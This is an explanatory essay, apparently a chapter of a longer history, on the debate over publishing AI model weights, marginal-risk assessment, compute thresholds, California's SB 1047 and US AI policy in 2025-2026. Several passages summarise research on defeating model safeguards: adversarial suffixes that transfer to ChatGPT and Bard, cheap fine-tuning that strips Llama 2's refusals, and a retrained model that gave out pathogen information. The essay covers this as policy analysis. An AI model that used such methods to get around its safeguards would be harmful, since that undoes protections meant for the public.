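In February 2024 Leahy debated Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind Beff Jezos, on Scarfe's podcast, in a recording that lasts almost three hours. The first fifteen minutes of argument were about whether any technology should be banned, according to the chapter list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). Verdon founded e/acc, a movement known for opposing all restrictions, but he eventually conceded that some technologies might have to be banned, according to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, notes by a listener who felt closer to e/acc on practical questions.

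Leahy also asked whether the blueprints of the F-16 fighter should be open source, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. The listener found these questions evasive. In a later post, which a commenter quoted below the notes, Leahy explained that he wanted to know whether an opponent who believed advanced AI was dangerous would agree that nobody should open-source it. If not, evidence about the danger can't change the opponent's view on release, so there is no point in arguing about the danger. Leahy said that more than one person he had debated took this position, and Hotz had come very close to it. Verdon allowed for bans in principle, so the evidence did matter in his case.

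The two men then disagreed about timing. Verdon thought that better policies and institutions were worth having but that it was "far too early" for them, and he apparently gave no criterion for when the time would come. Leahy said he did not know which technology would go wrong or when, only that a civilisation that keeps rolling the dice, with no plan to stop, will eventually roll death. He wanted society to build institutions that could manage powerful technology before anyone created it. He said the existing ones could not, which is a problem for his position because it relies on a government to keep weights closed in the meantime.

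In his timestamped notes for *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of e/acc, heard Verdon alternate between modest and sweeping claims. Mowshowitz also recorded Verdon briefly admitting that he ultimately valued other things besides growth and free energy. A follower of e/acc who accepts this can't decide whether to release a model only by asking which choice produces more growth.

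### The case for release

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote the fullest early defence of open models, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). It responded to a proposal for standards and licences that Anderljung and colleagues had published a few days earlier. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. In his view, a regulator who demands such a guarantee leaves the developer only one option: to keep the model private and sell a narrow service based on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

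The people inside the company still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Rivals will have to steal a model or train their own, which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million. The most powerful technology in the world would end up with the very rich and with thieves, while ordinary people had only the restricted service. Howard thought a gap that large could lead to violence and the subjugation of whole societies. A licensing board that decided who could build such models might become the most powerful group in the world.

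He also doubted that anyone could enforce the limits. Weights are easy to copy, and gamers own the same kind of chips that train AI. He argued that gamers could train a model together over the internet, so effective control would require surveillance of home computers. The argument about gamers was weak in 2023, because training a large model means constantly passing huge amounts of data between chips, and home connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. Nobody had trained a frontier model over home connections.

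Howard would still regulate the use of AI in risky fields such as medicine and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers, which would be a big job but much smaller than restricting all the world's computers. Securing equipment is a good approach when an attacker needs a particular device, but it does not help against fraud or cyberattacks, which can be carried out with an ordinary laptop.

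Howard's argument about power has another gap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all kept the weights of their best models private, though no regulator required it. Rejecting licences leaves companies such as Meta free to publish weights for as long as it suits them, but does not make any company do so.

Verdon made the political argument more bluntly, comparing access to AI with Americans' constitutional right to bear arms. In Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, a late-2024 video interview that asks whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", he discussed how to keep artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human mind can) out of the control of any single company or government. The reasoning is that if the state has powerful AI, citizens need their own to resist it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* described the same stakes in 2026 as a choice between "free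 yeomen vs. corporate serfs". But Americans can own rifles and not nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports a right to some level of AI without settling what level. Verdon also had a commercial interest, as his company, Extropic, had raised about $14 million to develop chips for running AI.

A third argument for release is that outsiders find flaws. Much of the internet runs on open-source software such as Linux, which anybody can inspect and repair, and Howard expected AI to benefit in the same way if the world's best security and biology researchers had full access to models. Zou and colleagues (2023) gave an early example the same month in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used open models to search for strings of apparent nonsense that make a model answer harmful requests, and the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT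 and Google's Bard. The companies behind the closed models learned of a weakness that their own staff had not fixed, but an attacker could have used the same open models to find it and kept it secret.

### The case against release

The strongest opposing paper was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by a group led by Elizabeth Seger at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. Seger and her colleagues accepted that open-source software had been a great success and that most AI models could safely be open-sourced too, but they argued that some models, perhaps in the near future, would be too dangerous to release, at least at first.

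Safety advocates saw more reason to wait because release is permanent. A developer unsure how dangerous a model is can keep the weights closed, learn more and still publish them next year. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Leahy said that once hobbyists around the planet are running a system on their own hardware, "there will be no shut-off button."

*BadLlama* (Gade and colleagues, 2023) showed that less than $200 of further training could remove the refusal safeguards from a version of Llama 2 while preserving its general abilities.

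Seger and colleagues then asked whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. With ordinary software it often helps defenders more, because a researcher can report a flaw, the maker can correct it, and users can install the correction within days or weeks. Seger and colleagues gave reasons to expect defenders to benefit less with highly capable AI. Developers often can't fully correct a flaw in a model's behaviour, because nobody wrote that behaviour as lines of code. And some weaknesses an attacker might exploit, such as human credulity or the limits of the human immune system, take much longer to fix than a computer program.

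The group wanted to preserve the benefits of openness by other means. It proposed that developers release a model in stages, give vetted researchers deeper access, pay outsiders who find flaws, and let the public take part in decisions about the technology. Academics who want to study a model would lose little under this plan, but it would not give Howard what he cared about most, because the company or a regulator would still choose who gets access.

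Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reported that the investors Andreessen and Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, argued about releasing models one weekend in March 2024. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would "open source the Manhattan Project". Andreessen answered that if AI really was like the atomic bomb, the laboratories' security was hopelessly inadequate and Chinese spies had presumably stolen everything already. This is a fair criticism of the laboratories but a poor argument for releasing models. Most criminals still cannot get a model that one foreign government has stolen, and the laboratories can respond to weak security by improving it. Khosla's comparison is also flawed because, as Hotz had pointed out the year before, AI may cure diseases, whereas a bomb only destroys.

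### Buterin's third answer

In *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay responding to Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin thought both camps were asking the wrong question, because the direction of technology mattered as much as its speed. He agreed that technology had done immense good and that delay has victims, but he thought the pursuit of profit alone would not lead technology in the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

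The idea rests on a claim about politics. Where defence is easy, people can live safely without a strong ruler. Buterin's example was Switzerland, whose mountains are hard to invade and whose regions have long governed themselves. Where attack is easy, people either suffer or hand power to someone who promises to protect them. Inventions that help defenders therefore make people safer and freer at once, and Buterin looked for them in four areas:

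- **Large physical threats.** Sturdy infrastructure and local supplies of energy and food help people survive a war or disaster.
- **Disease.** Cleaner indoor air, early detection and quick vaccine development make natural and engineered pandemics less deadly.
- **Computer attacks.** Cryptography lets people prove who they are, or that a transaction is valid, without trusting a central authority.
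- **Deception.** Tools such as Community Notes, through which users of X add corrections to misleading posts, help people judge claims without an official censor.

Buterin was less confident about AI itself, and put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%. He rejected the plan to have one international body build the most advanced AI, because everyone would depend on that body staying benign. He also doubted Hotz's idea that many AIs would balance one another. The Ethereum community had worked for years to stop any one program or company from dominating its network, and Buterin had seen how strongly the network drifted back towards concentration. He expected the same among AIs, with much more at stake. He was most hopeful about building tools that keep people involved in the machine's thinking, and perhaps one day connecting brains and computers directly.

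Buterin's proposal avoids a choice between trusting Meta's customers and trusting the government, but it doesn't tell a developer what to do with a particular set of weights. A model that finds security flaws can help a software owner fix them or an attacker exploit them. Defences also take time to build. A country may need ten years to put air filters in its schools, while a developer can publish a model in an afternoon. Buterin and Verdon later debated each other, and a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* sums up d/acc as accelerating "more carefully", which suggests that on the most capable models Buterin was closer to the safety advocates than the name implies.

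### Measuring marginal risk

By early 2024 each side had a long list of possible harms or benefits, but there was no agreed way to measure them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 colleagues proposed assessing an open model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools, including closed models and search engines.

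A study of whether an open model helps people find dangerous instructions needs a comparison group that uses a search engine instead. Suppose 12 of 20 people given the model find the instructions. If 11 of another 20 find them with a search engine, the model has added one success in 20, which could easily be chance. If none of the second group succeeds, the model has added 12.

The framework has six steps. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues tried it on attackers who use open models to find security flaws in software, with roughly these results:

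1. **Name the threat.** Say who would do what, and how. Here, criminals or hostile states use an open language model to search programs for flaws that they can exploit.
2. **Measure the existing risk.** Ask how much of this happens without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program endless odd inputs until it crashes.
3. **List the existing defences.** Software companies ran the same tools on their own products, paid outsiders to report flaws, and sent out corrections.
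4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Compare attackers who have the open model with attackers who do not. The group found little evidence that the open models of the time made such attacks easier.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can adapt.** Defenders could use the same models to find flaws first, and companies had begun to do so.
6. **State the assumptions.** The conclusion held only if defenders kept up with attackers, and if later models did not change the balance.

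They concluded that the marginal risk was low for the models of early 2024, except for sexual images of real people made without consent. They found the marginal risk of these considerable, because open image generators had made them quick and cheap to produce and victims had few defences. The framework could therefore produce findings against open models, although several of its creators had publicly defended them.

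The group then used the six steps to review seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, including disinformation, voice cloning and biological weapons. They found six of the seven incomplete, including Seger's paper, which they assessed on cybersecurity. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models had made society less safe.

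Gopal and colleagues (2023) gave hackathon participants two versions of Llama 2 and asked them to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version the researchers had retrained to stop refusing gave some participants nearly all the key information. This was good evidence that Meta's safeguards could be removed, but the study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show how much the model added. RAND, a research institute, ran that comparison in a study published in January 2024. Its teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were.

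Those results described the models of 2023 and could not show that the next generation would be harmless. The framework is also risky to rely on alone, for two reasons. First, its baseline moves, so if each new model adds a little to what the last one made possible, every release can pass while the total danger grows a great deal. Regulators can address this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting year. Second, someone has to decide what happens when evidence is missing. Accelerationists would allow release until a study finds marginal risk, while safety advocates would withhold the weights until a study finds none. Because six of the seven studies were incomplete in 2024, the decision to release a model depended almost entirely on that choice.

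### The American government's advice

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, to assess the benefits and risks of publishing the weights of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security or public health. An NTIA official called the task an "important homework assignment" at an event recorded in CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy*.

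The NTIA signalled early that it was looking for a middle course. "This is not a binary choice about how we release models," a speaker said in CDT's *Launch of NTIAs Public Consultation Process* (2024), and asked for policies that would provide both safety and broad access. The agency received more than 300 public comments.

Its report, published on 30 July 2024, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. The NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It also found too little to rule them out for ever, and recommended that the government prepare in three ways:

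- **Collect evidence**, by supporting research into the risks of both open and closed models and by keeping the ability to test them.
- **Evaluate it** against indicators for particular dangers. One was the time that open models took to match the best closed ones, because a closed model gives an early view of what anybody will soon be able to download.
- **Be ready to act** if the indicators showed a serious risk, with limits on access to the weights among the options.

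The official advice supported the freedom to publish, as accelerationists wanted, but gave safety advocates a statement that this freedom depended on evidence. It resembled the reporting duties that Anderljung and colleagues had wanted as a first step, without the licences. The advice was not binding, and a separate argument had already begun over whether the law should set a compute threshold.

Monitoring could also influence only future releases. On 23 July, a week before the report, Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the day.

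## 2023 to 2024: compute thresholds and California's SB 1047

Most officials who wanted to act before anyone could measure a model's marginal risk chose which models to watch by the amount of computation used to train them. Between October 2023 and August 2024, the White House, the European Union and the California legislature each wrote a FLOP threshold into a rule, and accelerationists and safety advocates began to argue about the wording of particular clauses.

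### Three thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers only to provide information. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, presumably because even a small specialised model could help design a pathogen.

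Companies had to report what they were training or planned to train, who held the model's weights and how they were protected, and how the model performed in safety tests. Until the government wrote testing standards, companies had to include the results of any tests of the model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

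The order did not require permission to train or publish anything. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines a lower threshold with heavier duties. Under *Article 51*, as given on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But the provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission must also update the threshold when technology makes this necessary, though the text of July 2026 still had 10²⁵.

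Open models get a partial exemption. Under *Article 53*, also on the AI Act Service Desk, a provider that publishes its weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Once a model counts as a systemic risk, the exemption ends and an open developer has the same duties as a closed one. The Act does not forbid publishing weights, however much computation was used to train the model.

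Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. The version that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to any "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

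Because a model had to meet both conditions, the cost threshold could matter more than the compute threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post about a later California bill, cites 2025 estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $80 million, a developer could have used 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations before SB 1047 applied. As chips became cheaper, the amount of compute allowed before the bill applied would have risen further without an amendment.

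### Which models the thresholds catch

The formula for training computation, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives an estimate for any model whose size and training data are public. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the EU threshold, but Meta would have needed 2.6 times as much computation to reach the American one.

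Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters in total. For each token, however, it uses only 32 billion of them, which are known as its active parameters. The rest do no arithmetic on that token, so they don't count in the formula. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴

Kimi K2's training compute was below both thresholds and about a thirteenth of Llama 3.1's, although Kimi K2 was much better at programming and mathematics. A year after Llama 3.1 came out, the EU's presumption of systemic risk therefore applied to Llama but not to Kimi K2, the stronger model.

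In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, had explained why this would happen. Startups, universities and the Chinese companies that American export controls had cut off from the best chips all had a strong incentive to do more with less computation, he wrote. They found improvements every week and published many of them for anyone to use. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a broader criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She asked whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of computation, and doubted that regulators could predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

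A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as the industry spends more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many companies, including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He therefore expected the EU to regulate far more companies than it had planned to. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028.

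By November 2026, former White House adviser David Sacks was making the same complaint about a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Raising a threshold can exempt those smaller companies, but it also lets through more models like Kimi K2, and lowering it does the opposite. No single number solves both problems, so the first drafts of SB 1047 did not rely on computation alone.

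### How the bill changed

The bill grew partly out of a conversation between Wiener and a safety advocate, who had worked out what to say about AI risk in the car on the way to the senator's office. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* gives the supporters' account. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024.

In that version, a developer could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that its model had no hazardous capability and was not close to having one. The finding had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications, according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Legislators eventually removed this option. In *Thoughts on SB 1047*, one supporter regretted the change, arguing that it raised compliance costs without improving safety.

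The early drafts covered any model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. The second test might have caught an efficient model such as Kimi K2. But it would eventually have caught startups too, because performance that cost $100 million in 2024 would become cheap within a few years. Developers would also have had to predict a model's performance before training it. Legislators replaced the performance test with the $100 million minimum. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz thought this change severely weakened the bill, though it did let small companies know for certain that the bill did not apply to them.

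Other amendments reduced the legal risk for the developers that remained:

| | Earlier drafts | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the model was safe | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harm |
| Developer's statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no mention of perjury |
| New state body | A Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board inside an existing agency |
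| Fines for developers | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

The phrase "reasonable assurance" alarmed people who thought it meant proof. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* argued that it meant something closer to following the proper procedure, probably using the kind of tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already ran. American courts have applied "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, for well over a century, but never to the training of an AI model.

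### What the final bill required

SB 1047 focused on "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, as well as other similarly grave harms.

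SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This put a version of the marginal-risk test into the bill, months after Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had proposed theirs.

The developer of a covered model had duties at each stage:

1. **Before training**, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions in which it would shut the model down. The public would see an edited copy, and the state's attorney general could ask for the full one.
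2. **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.
3. **After release**, it had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and send the attorney general a statement of compliance every year. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor annually and publish an edited version of the audit.

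The bill protected employees who told the state about dangers. It also required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

Developers did not need a state licence and decided for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release. If a developer was wrong, the attorney general could sue. The fine was at most 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and at most 30% for later ones. A company that had spent $100 million on computing power would pay up to $10 million the first time, far less than the $500 million of damage in the bill's definition of critical harm. The attorney general could also seek compensation, punitive damages and a court order.

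A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider, among other things, how its protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer could not rely on matching the weakest protocol in the industry. But the comparison gave the largest companies, which already had safety teams, considerable influence over what other developers would have to do.

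### What the bill meant for open weights

The shutdown requirement caused much of the alarm about open models, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. But the final bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training, the model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them. If Meta had published a covered model, it would have had to be able to turn off only the copies on its own servers. The duty to report incidents involving modified versions had the same limit.

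SB 1047's release rules required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative would cause or enable a critical harm, whoever was running it. The developer's tests also had to account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The BadLlama experiment had shown in 2023 that removing safeguards could cost less than $200, so a developer that published weights could hardly rely on having trained its model to refuse harmful requests.

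SB 1047's definition of a derivative included a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out a $200 modification. The gap was probably a drafting mistake, and developers could not have relied on it, because they had to consider such changes in testing anyway and the original model might still have "materially enabled" the harm.

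The effect on an open developer therefore depended on the model:

- A model below either the computation threshold or the cost threshold created no duties, however capable it was.
- A covered model that could not help with a critical harm, even after someone had removed its safeguards, could go online once the developer had done the testing and paperwork.
- A covered model that could give such help would usually have had to stay closed. With no control over filters or accounts once the weights were public, the developer would have found it much harder to show that the remaining risk was reasonable.

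The developer of an open model could not use its licence to shift all responsibility to users, because the bill voided such terms. A user whose spending on fine-tuning passed the $10 million threshold took on the duties for the resulting model, but almost nobody who adapted open models spent that much.

### Whether it would have ended open source

Ball said that the bill would "outlaw open models", which was wrong about open models in general. A supporter replied in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that it covered no existing open model and would not cover most future ones. Llama 3.1's training compute supports the reply, since it was the strongest open model of summer 2024 and had used well under half of 10²⁶ operations. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, only OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company, were publicly known to have trained anything above 10²⁶ by 2025. Kimi K2 would have been exempt by a wide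 margin.

Opponents also made a more careful argument about companies that had not yet decided whether to publish their next model. In June 2024, Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models (*SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, 2024). His firm had invested in many companies that build on open models.

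If Meta's lawyers could not predict what a court would call unreasonable several years later, the safest advice was to keep the weights private. Meta earned no direct revenue from giving Llama away, so even a small legal risk might have persuaded it to stop. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* was right that the bill's requirements would not affect developers who used or modified Llama, but if Meta had stopped publishing it, startups with no duties under the bill would still have lost the free models they depended on.

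Nobody can say how large this effect would have been, because the bill never became law. It would have applied only to the most expensive models, and Meta could already stop publishing whenever it liked. The bill would have restricted open release at the frontier, but only for models that were dangerous without their safeguards, which is what safety advocates wanted. Hotz would not have withheld any model, so he would have opposed the bill even if every clause had been clear.

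Some of the trouble came from drafting that assumed one company builds a product and keeps control of it. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, found the same assumption in later California bills, and reported that open-source developers had persuaded legislators to change them without giving up the bills' safety goals. In SB 1047, the words "controlled by a developer" similarly limited the shutdown rule to models that a developer still controlled.

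### The vote and the veto

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises that the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. A company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead. An analysis for the California State Assembly quoted current and former OpenAI employees, who had written in June that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thought transparency was the main thing the bill added to existing law.

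Some opponents of the bill supported other forms of AI regulation. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball supported reporting requirements for frontier models and compulsory safety standards in particular industries. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought the bill was well-intended but would harm American innovation. Others said that national security was a matter for Congress, which had passed no law regulating frontier AI.

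The companies were also divided over the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the final amendments, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned one of the few companies the bill was likely to cover, supported it. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Kris Yotam's wiki article on the act.

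Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". His other main objection was that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and instead imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

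The first reason has held up fairly well, since Kimi K2 soon showed how much a developer could do below the threshold. But it is a reason to cover more models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz was exasperated that Newsom had rejected the bill for being too narrow when most of its opponents thought it already went too far.

The second reason is weaker. Rules about use make sense for a model that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but not for one that can help someone make a weapon, because that person will not register the use as high-risk. SB 1047 also did not set a standard for each function. It would have required a developer to test the model once before release and review its procedures every year, however customers used it.

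In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener, against the accelerationists, that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and on the day of the veto he recruited experts to help write them, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Li, whose AI startup had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), was to lead the group. California, New York and Illinois later passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them.

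### The argument over FLOP rules in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government had just begun to restrict Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models without using a FLOP threshold. That month Joshua Achiam, Adrien Ecoffet and Yo Shavit, who have all worked at OpenAI, argued about whether safety advocates had wasted their effort on FLOP rules or had been right to use them to shield small developers. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) complained of officials "banning and unbanning products with no process or transparency", and laughed at safety advocates for disliking the restrictions they got after years of asking for them.

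It is easy to argue from the record that the effort was wasted. Biden's threshold lasted less than 15 months, and California's never took effect. Safety advocates also gave their opponents an easy target by defending a number that everyone knew was a rough measure. Much of the 2024 debate was about whether 10²⁶ was the right threshold, when the same people could have been working on better tests for dangerous abilities.

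Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended FLOP rules within weeks of the veto and came up again in the 2026 exchange. It treats a threshold only as a filter for choosing which models to test. Without the filter, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. If developers released 2,000 models in a year and a thorough test cost $500,000, testing all of them would cost $1 billion, while testing the ten largest would cost $5 million.

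Regulators could instead filter models by their number of users or their effects, but they can measure these only after release, which is too late for the dangers that safety advocates fear most. *Transformer* concedes that computation is a crude measure and that models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain ability by reasoning for longer before they answer, make it cruder. It suggests counting the computation used in later training or in answering, or adding a performance test like the one legislators had removed from SB 1047, though it calls such a test "a bit of a fudge".

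Those who said the rules would protect small developers were right. Under SB 1047, a startup could have confirmed from its cloud bill that it had no duties, whereas the companies hit by the June 2026 restrictions had no such certainty. Sacks used the same reasoning in October 2026, when he said the ideas in a draft federal bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported.

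A FLOP threshold exempts developers whose training runs are small, but by 2025 a small training run was no longer a good sign that a model was weak. The threshold works best for finding a new danger early, since the largest models have usually been the first to show a new ability. Once other developers can reproduce that ability with a tenth of the computation, regulators need another way to find the models that have it.

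## 2025: accelerationists in office and the fight over state laws

Donald Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order, with its 10²⁶ reporting threshold, on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, suspend or revise whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI, and write an action plan within 180 days.

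Trump put three advisers in charge of the plan, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who held the new post of special adviser for AI and crypto. The chief lobbyist for Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was regularly the first outsider White House officials and senior Republican aides called about AI policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

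In February Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to other governments at a summit in Paris. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said. He argued that restricting AI would protect established companies and could kill the industry as it was taking off. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his line that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". The free-market think tank R Street praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. But Vance added that not all safety concerns should "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The United States did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

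### DeepSeek and competition with China

On the day of Trump's inauguration the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 seemed to compete with the best American chatbots at a fraction of the cost, and it jolted their makers, as Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* recalled. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model, V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

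6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The extra training that turned V3 into R1 added little to this, and the total was about a thirtieth of the threshold that Trump had just abolished.

Andreessen had warned in 2023 that American rules would help China, but no Chinese open model was then close to the best American ones. After R1, American companies could no longer keep strong reasoning models from the public by withholding their own weights. Withholding them could only leave programmers in other countries to build on a Chinese model. Sacks was still citing the AI race a year later, when he warned that America could lose it through "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

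Anthropic's Dario Amodei drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, that the United States should tighten limits on advanced chip sales to China. The administration promised stricter enforcement of export controls, but according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Sacks, he was also instrumental in a deal to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China. Defenders of such sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Still, the chips contribute directly to a rival's progress, and it is hard to see why anyone who fears a Chinese victory would worry more about a safety report than about chip sales.

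The argument from competition also depends on how much a rule slows developers down. Accelerationists often used it against both a six-month halt and a requirement to publish safety plans. The halt would have used up most or all of the American lead over DeepSeek, while publishing a safety plan takes a few employees some weeks.

### The AI Action Plan

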